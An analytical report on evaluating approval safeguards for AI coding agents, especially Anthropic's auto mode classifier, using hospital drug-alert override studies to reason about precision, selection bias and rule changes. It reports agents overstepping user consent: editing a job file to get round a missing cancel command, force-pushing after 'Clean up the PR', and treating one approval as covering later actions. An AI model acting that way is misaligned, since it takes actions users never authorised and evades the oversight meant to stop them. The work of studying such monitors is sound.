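The 93 actions in the last row of the table were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review by the classifier. For example, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it could edit the file that listed the jobs. Including these actions raises the miss rate from 70% to 81% but leaves precision at 55%, because precision counts only blocked actions. A safeguard could therefore have excellent precision even if most dangerous actions never reached it.

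Service restarts also lower the 55% figure considerably. They account for 13 of the 22 mistaken blocks but only one of the 27 correct ones. Ji and colleagues note that after a block the agent often retried the restarts one at a time, and each blocked retry counted as another mistake. Without the restarts, 26 of 35 blocks were right, or 74%.

Precision can also stay nearly the same when the error rates change. When the request concerned a high-impact environment, such as production, the share of safe actions that auto mode blocked rose from 9% to 35%. Precision only fell from 57% to 54%, because the classifier also blocked more of the unsafe actions.

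Labels taken from the fixed lists can still be disputed. In one of the vaguest wordings, a stale job merely "could use attention", and the list counts this as permission to cancel it. Anthropic designed its classifier to be stricter, so that a question like "can we fix this?" does not authorise anything. Some of the blocks that Ji and colleagues count as mistakes may therefore be ones Anthropic intended.

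A person also checked 50 of the model's labels and agreed with 44, which Ji and colleagues report as a κ of 0.82. As in the intensive care study, this is higher than a yes-or-no label would allow (about 0.76 here), so they were probably comparing finer categories. If those categories included whether auto mode had blocked the action, which is a matter of record, part of the agreement required no judgment.

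Ji and colleagues present the benchmark as a stress test and say it does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads differ. They ran each request once, in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

The harmless twins in *Shall We Approve?* also provide labels that don't depend on users' approvals. The paper tested auto mode with an OpenAI model in place of the classifier's usual one. Harm followed in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% without an approval step. The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox that it can roll back, then shows a reviewing model what the command changed. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the twins.

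The table puts these evaluations side by side. The last column applies each pair of error rates to the same base rate.

| Evaluation | Dangerous blocked | Harmless blocked | Precision in the test | Precision at 10 dangerous per 10,000 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 83% | 0.4% | Not measured | 17% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, auto-review | 90.3% | 0.9% | Not measured | 9% |
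| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier saw | 30% | 32% | 55% | 0.1% |
| *Shall We Approve?*, Caper | 84.3% | 1.0% | 99% | 8% |

The last column shows that even a 99% precision cannot be carried over to everyday work if it was measured on a test set in which half the cases are dangerous. The column is not a forecast for the bottom two rows, because the harmless cases in those tests closely resemble the dangerous ones, and a safeguard would block far fewer ordinary commands, such as running a test suite.

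### The flagged-session comparison

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of real coding sessions from May and June that had been flagged and that a model had graded on the severity and explicitness scales described earlier. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained production-level harm or worse that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions.

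Both numbers count harm that got through, so neither measures block precision, the share of actions stopped by auto mode that were dangerous. As a comparison of harm, they are also subject to selection bias, because users chose their mode and the safety systems determined which sessions were flagged.

Auto mode was optional at the time, so its users may have differed in experience and in the work they gave the agent. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and users who followed that advice did their riskiest work in manual mode. The 6.3% and 2.4% figures measure production-level harm, so manual sessions could have more of it even if auto mode prevented none.

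Flagging matters because flagged sessions are the denominator. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode and 63 in each contained serious unintended harm, all of which the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions, the shares of flagged sessions with such harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally harmful. This could happen if an attempted dangerous command is enough to trigger a flag, because auto mode would block many such attempts and more of its flagged sessions would be ones in which nothing went wrong.

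The published shares could also understate auto mode's advantage. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and only 500 auto mode sessions, there would be 63 harmful sessions in manual mode and 12 in auto mode, about a fifth as many. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions of each kind it flagged or how many there were in total, so a reader can't tell which case is closer to the truth. It reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested, which rules out a lucky choice of cut-off but does not address either kind of selection.

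The grader may also have treated requests differently in the two modes. In auto mode, a user who wants a blocked deletion to go ahead can type an instruction that names it, and the grader would presumably score the deletion as explicitly requested and leave it out of the count. In manual mode, the user might click "yes" on the same deletion. Anthropic does not say whether a click counted as an explicit request. If it did not, the same decision would count as harm in manual mode but not in auto mode.

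Some features of the data probably favour manual mode instead. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, so each has more opportunities for harm, and a comparison per action might show a wider gap. The figures also cover only accounts that agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and nobody outside the company knows how those accounts differ from the rest.

The manual group also measures human judgement imperfectly. Many users had allow rules, so some of the harm in those sessions may have come from actions that no person reviewed. The 6.3% describes manual mode as people used it, which is the right comparison for choosing a default but not for judging how well users spot danger when a prompt appears.

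Anthropic could remove much of the uncertainty with data it already holds. It could grade a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not, and report harm per session and per action. It could also use the August change of default, which moved many users into auto mode without their choosing it. Comparing the same accounts before and after the switch, excluding people who had set their own default, would remove most of the first kind of selection, though other product changes in those weeks could still affect the result.

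## Changing a safeguard in response to overrides

A team can use overrides to find kinds of warning that are nearly always wrong and rules that have faults. Overrides are weaker evidence that a rule is safe to remove, because without the rule the team gets no new warnings or labelled outcomes to show whether removing it was a mistake.

### Warnings that are nearly always wrong

A team has to account for the warnings users heeded before it can call a class of warning nearly always wrong. If users override 98% of the warnings in a class and 0.5% of the overridden actions do harm, precision is at most 2.5%, even if every heeded warning was right. If users override only 60% and the harm rate is the same, precision could be about 40%, so the team would have to review the heeded warnings before removing any warnings.

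Alerts about continuous infusions in the high-dose study come close to this standard. Reviewers accepted 426 of the 429 overrides. Wong and colleagues advise the hospital to remove dose alerts that coincide with its own dosing guidelines, mainly those for infusions. They don't report how many infusion alerts prescribers heeded. If prescribers heeded 7%, the share for all alerts, they heeded about 32. Adding the 3 overrides that reviewers didn't accept, at most 8% of infusion alerts gave a good reason to change the order.

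The match with the hospital's guidelines also supports the advice, regardless of what prescribers overrode. Judging by the doses listed, none of the study's eleven adverse events followed a continuous infusion. An infusion far above the guideline dose would still trigger an alert.

Wong and colleagues also suggest concentrating on the 89 drugs, out of 139, for which reviewers judged every override appropriate. This is riskier because an override that reviewers approve can still lead to an adverse event. Reviewers approved all 15 overrides for the antidepressant citalopram, but one of those patients became drowsy, and the researchers rated the drug as the definite cause. Morphine, haloperidol and glycopyrrolate are also among the 89, and each was linked to a possible adverse event.

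Small samples can also hide the correct alerts. If 10% of the alerts for a drug are right, and prescribers are equally likely to override right and wrong ones, there is a 28% chance that 12 overrides include no correct alert. A team that reviewed 12 overrides from each of 100 such classes would find about 28 classes with no correct alerts, even though none of those classes should be removed.

Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022), in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, proposed changes on broader grounds. They reviewed 11,350 of the most severe alerts at a hospital in Jeddah and suggested turning off four alerts and refining 14 others, which they estimate would remove 32% of the total. One alert concerned clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, taken with drugs that reduce stomach acid. They argued from published research that some of these acid-reducing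 drugs interfere with clopidogrel less than others, so the hospital could downgrade the alert. That argument does not depend on the override rate. They did not test how the changes would affect patients.

### Using reasons and comments to find faults

A rule is faulty if it fires in a case its own logic excludes. One clear case proves the fault, so biased selection of cases matters much less than it does when estimating precision.

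Some hospital software lets prescribers report a suspected fault in a warning by choosing "Inaccurate warning" as their reason for overriding it. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (Rehr, Wong and colleagues, 2018) reports that prescribers in six intensive care units chose this reason for 268 of 26,501 overrides (1.0%). Two reviewers examined the 93 of these that concerned allergies, doses or drug interactions.

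| Alert type | Marked "Inaccurate warning" | Override judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
| All | 93 | 61 (66%) |

The allergy overrides exposed specific errors. The software had recorded salt water as an ingredient of heparin, so a patient with a heparin allergy set off an alert for potassium chloride in salt water. Naeem and colleagues found a similar fault at the Jeddah hospital. In another case, an allergy to seafood had become an allergy to iodine, which set off an alert for the heart drug amiodarone.

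The interaction alerts show that users and reviewers can mean different things by "inaccurate". Most of the 15 alerts were about drugs that can lengthen the QTc interval, and the reviewers counted an override as inappropriate if the patient was at risk, however rare the harm. Prescribers who called these alerts inaccurate may have meant that they were watching the patient closely and weren't worried. A team that removed every alert users called inaccurate would have removed these too.

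Also, only 22 of the 493 prescribers who overrode an alert ever used the label, so its absence is weak evidence of whether a rule works.

Free-text comments have more detail. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, studied alerts at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, after a student researcher noticed how angry some override comments were. Nobody had been reading the comments routinely. They took the 120 rules with at least ten comments, sampled up to 50 comments for each, and checked them against patients' records and the rule's logic. They classed 62 rules as broken, meaning at least one alert had fired contrary to the rule's stated logic. Another 13 worked as written but ignored something important in the chart.

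One broken rule, meant to warn about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, fired whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After a repair, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the software had filed it under a different class.

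Ranking rules by the share of alerts that drew a comment put only 8 faulty rules in the top 20, fewer than the 12 or 13 expected from a random ranking. Ranking them by the share of comments that contained irritated words and punctuation put 16 there. A trained text classifier identified 17 but took much more work to build. Partners now emails the previous day's comments to the staff who maintain the rules, with the irritated ones highlighted.

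These results depend on users writing meaningful comments. At the two Riyadh hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues studied, prescribers gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides and typed text for fewer than 0.5%. Of the typed entries, 68% were meaningless characters. Users also comment on things other than a warning's accuracy. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood pressure alert, doctors wrote that another physician should handle the matter or that the alert disrupted their work.

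Users often explain their overrides in messages to the agent, without filling out a form. For example, a user might answer a block with "that folder is rebuilt every night", a fact the rule doesn't account for. A team can collect the messages that follow blocks and read those that dispute the warning. It should leave out the agent's own explanations, since they defend an action the agent proposed.

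Comments cannot reveal a rule that has stopped firing, because there is no warning to comment on. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that hospital alerts often malfunction for long periods and that a failure to fire is particularly hard to detect. Common causes include software upgrades, changed codes and accidental edits to rules. An agent's rule could similarly stop firing if a tool renames a command.

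### What clinicians said when asked which alerts to turn off

Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked whether frequent overrides justify removing an alert. At Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, they chose 24 drug-interaction alerts that accounted for 72% of all overridden interaction alerts in October 2005. They interviewed six people each from internal medicine, cardiology, surgery and the hospital pharmacy. Each person judged whether the hospital could safely turn off each of the 24 alerts for everyone.

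At most 13 of the 24 respondents agreed on turning off any one alert. The table shows the four most overridden alerts and one other, with counts from *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009), the thesis that includes the study.

| Drug combination | Overrides in the month | Internists for turning off | Cardiologists | Surgeons | Pharmacists | Total of 24 |
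|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitor and diuretic | 312 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Selective beta blocker and insulin | 160 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| Two drugs that lengthen the QTc | 154 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACE inhibitor and potassium-saving diuretic | 112 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Potassium and potassium-saving diuretic | 41 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 11 |

No respondent wanted to turn off the QTc alert, although doctors overrode it about five times a day. Across all 24 alerts, respondents were somewhat more willing to turn off those that doctors overrode more often (correlation 0.44), but their willingness was unrelated to the interaction's severity rating in the national drug database.

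Much of the disagreement came from differences in how people worked. Internists wanted to drop alerts about potassium because they measured it routinely, while surgeons admitted they didn't and wanted to keep the alerts. Cardiologists sometimes combine a beta blocker with verapamil on purpose to slow the heart, but the same combination can harm other patients. Some respondents, more often residents than specialists, said an alert could be dropped because they never acted on it. Van der Sijs and colleagues consider several of these reasons questionable on safety grounds.

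The pharmacists recommended turning alerts off in 64 of their 144 answers (44%), compared with 5 of 144 for the surgeons. The hospital's pharmacists see only the alerts that doctors have overridden. Their knowledge of drugs may explain the difference, but anyone who reviews only overrides sees the alerts at their least useful.

The study measured the opinions of 24 people at one hospital, which isn't enough to establish which alerts are safe to remove. But it shows that one group's overrides may be reasonable only because of a precaution that other groups don't take. For example, engineers might override warnings about deleting cloud storage because their storage keeps old versions. If a team removed the warning for everyone, analysts whose storage doesn't keep old versions would lose it too. The team should instead exempt storage that keeps old versions from the warning.

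### A narrower rule that kept its precision and missed more patients

In May 2007 the Dutch national drug database cut the number of drugs that could trigger the QTc alert from 30 to 20, after hospitals complained about too many alerts. In *Unintended consequences of reducing QT-alert overload*, van der Sijs, Kowlesar and colleagues (2009) applied the new rule to alerts from 2006 to see what effect it would have had. Of 368 patients whose doctors had overridden the alert, 49 met the study's criteria, which included a heart tracing before the override and another within a month after it. In 15 of the 49, the QTc was dangerously long or had increased by a large amount.

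| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 49 | 23 |
| Patients at risk among them | 15 | 7 |
| Precision | 31% | 30% |
| Patients at risk without an alert | 0 | 8 |

The new rule would have halved the number of alerts with almost no change in precision, but it would have missed 8 of the 15 patients at risk. A hospital that tracked only override rates and precision might have called the rule a success. The rule was based only on the drugs, while the risk also depended on age, heart disease and kidney function.

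The 49 patients had more risk factors on average than those the researchers left out, so 31% probably overstates the old rule's precision. The comparison also assumes that the old rule missed nobody. The researchers could count the eight patients only because the old rule was still firing when the hospital treated them.

### How approvals can end the testing of a rule

Suppose a rule warns about 1,000 deletions a month, 50 of which would do harm. Users override the warning for 20 of the harmful deletions and 855 of the 950 harmless ones. The rule's precision is 5%, but only 2.3% of the overrides do harm. The team removes any rule whose overrides do harm less than 3% of the time, so it drops this one. Later, agents start working in shared folders, and harmful deletions become four times as common.

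| Per month | Rule in force | Rule dropped | Rule dropped, agents in shared folders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions the rule would flag | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful ones | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Harmful ones that run | 20 | 50 | 200 |
| Outcomes available to label | 875 | 0 | 0 |

If the team had kept the rule, the harm rate among overrides would have risen to 10% and alerted them. Without the rule, the log contains no warnings, overrides or harm. The team might learn of the damage from a complaint, but nothing would connect it to the dropped rule. The same thing can happen when a user chooses "don't ask again".

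Adding exceptions one at a time has the same effect more slowly. Each exception removes the warnings that users override most often, so the remaining warnings look more precise and the team has less data on the outcomes of the commands it now trusts.

### When one approval counts for too much

A similar problem can arise within a single session. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its auto mode classifier had allowed and found that, in most cases, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In one case, it treated "Clean up the PR", a request about a proposed set of code changes, as consent to a force-push, which the user had not mentioned. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as consent to the new one.

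Anthropic does not say how many misses it examined. Its test set of real dangerous actions contained only about nine misses, so the finding may rest on a handful of cases. Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good.

Treating one approval as covering later actions also distorts the override record. Suppose a user approves a blocked force-push to their own branch, and the agent then force-pushes three other branches, damaging one that colleagues share. If the classifier treats the first approval as covering all four pushes, the log contains one harmless override and no warning for the push that did the damage. If the classifier had warned each time and the user had approved every push, the log would contain four overrides, one of them harmful.

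A team makes the same error when it allows all force-pushes because 200 users approved pushes to their own branches. Those users agreed to a particular action on a particular target. Anthropic's default exceptions are narrower, allowing the agent, for example, to push to the branch it is working on in that session and to install packages that the project already lists as requirements.

Claude Code's settings limit how far some exceptions can spread. According to Anthropic, the classifier ignores auto mode rules stored in a project's own settings files, so a shared project can't loosen the rules for everyone who opens it. Developers can add personal entries but can't delete their company's. A personal allow entry still creates an exception to soft blocks, including the company's. A company that wants a rule to hold despite such entries needs a hard deny entry or a deny rule in the general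 permission settings.

### Choosing whether to drop, narrow, keep or harden

A warning can be wrong most of the time and still be worth keeping. As before, p is precision, and u and v are the override rates for harmful and harmless actions. Let L be the loss from a harmful action, B the cost of stopping a harmless one, and R the cost of reading the warning. The average benefit per warning is

p × (1 − u) × L − (1 − p) × (1 − v) × B − R

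The deletion rule has a precision of 5%. Suppose a harmful deletion wastes two hours of work, stopping a harmless one wastes five minutes, and reading a warning takes 30 seconds. Every 1,000 warnings prevent 30 harmful deletions, which saves 60 hours. They also stop 95 harmless ones, which wastes about 8 hours, and users spend another 8 hours reading the warnings. The net saving is about 44 hours, although 95% of the warnings are wrong. At a precision of 0.5%, 1,000 warnings would save 6 hours and take up nearly 17, so the team should drop the rule.

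The formula doesn't account for excess warnings making users less careful with the others. It also works poorly for rare, very large losses, such as a leaked customer database, because the result depends almost entirely on a guess about their size. A team should not drop warnings about actions that risk such losses based on overrides alone.

If users approve most harmful actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, u is high and the warning prevents little harm, whatever its precision. The team can drop such a warning if the harm is small, but should replace it with a hard block or require a second person's approval if the harm is serious. A hard block on all 1,000 deletions would stop 950 harmless ones, so the team should block only a narrower set, such as deletions of production data.

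| Decision | When to choose it | What to sample afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | The harm is small and reversible, and even the highest plausible precision gives no net benefit | A random sample of actions the old rule would have flagged |
| Narrow | The safeguard can check a fact that separates harmless cases from the rest | Newly exempt actions, including whether the fact was true |
| Keep | The warning prevents more loss than it costs, or the evidence is too thin to tell | Heeded warnings as well as overrides |
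| Harden | The harm is serious or irreversible, and users often let it through | Blocked attempts, with replay on a copy where possible |

The team should first fix any faulty rules, because a broken rule's record is weak evidence of how a working one would perform. It should then group the warnings by type of action and target before looking at outcomes, so that it doesn't pick out groups that look safe by chance. For each group, it needs the harm rate among overrides, a reviewed sample of heeded warnings and the worst plausible harm.

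Before narrowing a rule, the team can apply the new version to past warnings, as the QTc researchers did, and count the harmful actions that would lose their warning. This test needs the warnings users heeded as well as the ones they overrode. In the deletion example, the overrides include only 20 of the 50 harmful deletions and leave out the 30 that users stopped, where the warning did the most good.

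After the team stops showing a rule's warnings, it can keep the rule running and record what it would have flagged. Reviewers then label a random 100 of those actions each month. For the deletion rule, they would find about 5 harmful actions at first and about 20 once agents moved into shared folders. If the team decides in advance to restore the warning when reviewers find 12 or more, it would have about a 99% chance of restoring it in the first month after the move, and would restore it needlessly in fewer than 1% of months without such a change.

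Silent recording, like randomly letting some blocked actions run, is suitable only where the team can undo the damage. When the team narrows a rule, it should also keep a set of dangerous commands that the safeguard must still stop. After every change to the rules or the classifier, it should check the safeguard against these commands without running them, to detect any rule that has stopped firing.

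Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021) suggests that hospitals check new alerts after one, three and six months. A team running an agent has reason to check its safeguard more often, because a new model or tool can change what the agent attempts within days.

Warnings that have been hardened into blocks need checks too, because the log doesn't show when a block has become unnecessary. Reviewers can examine a sample of the blocked attempts each quarter. Users also need a way to report mistaken blocks, since those who find a block intolerable may otherwise switch to a mode without safeguards.
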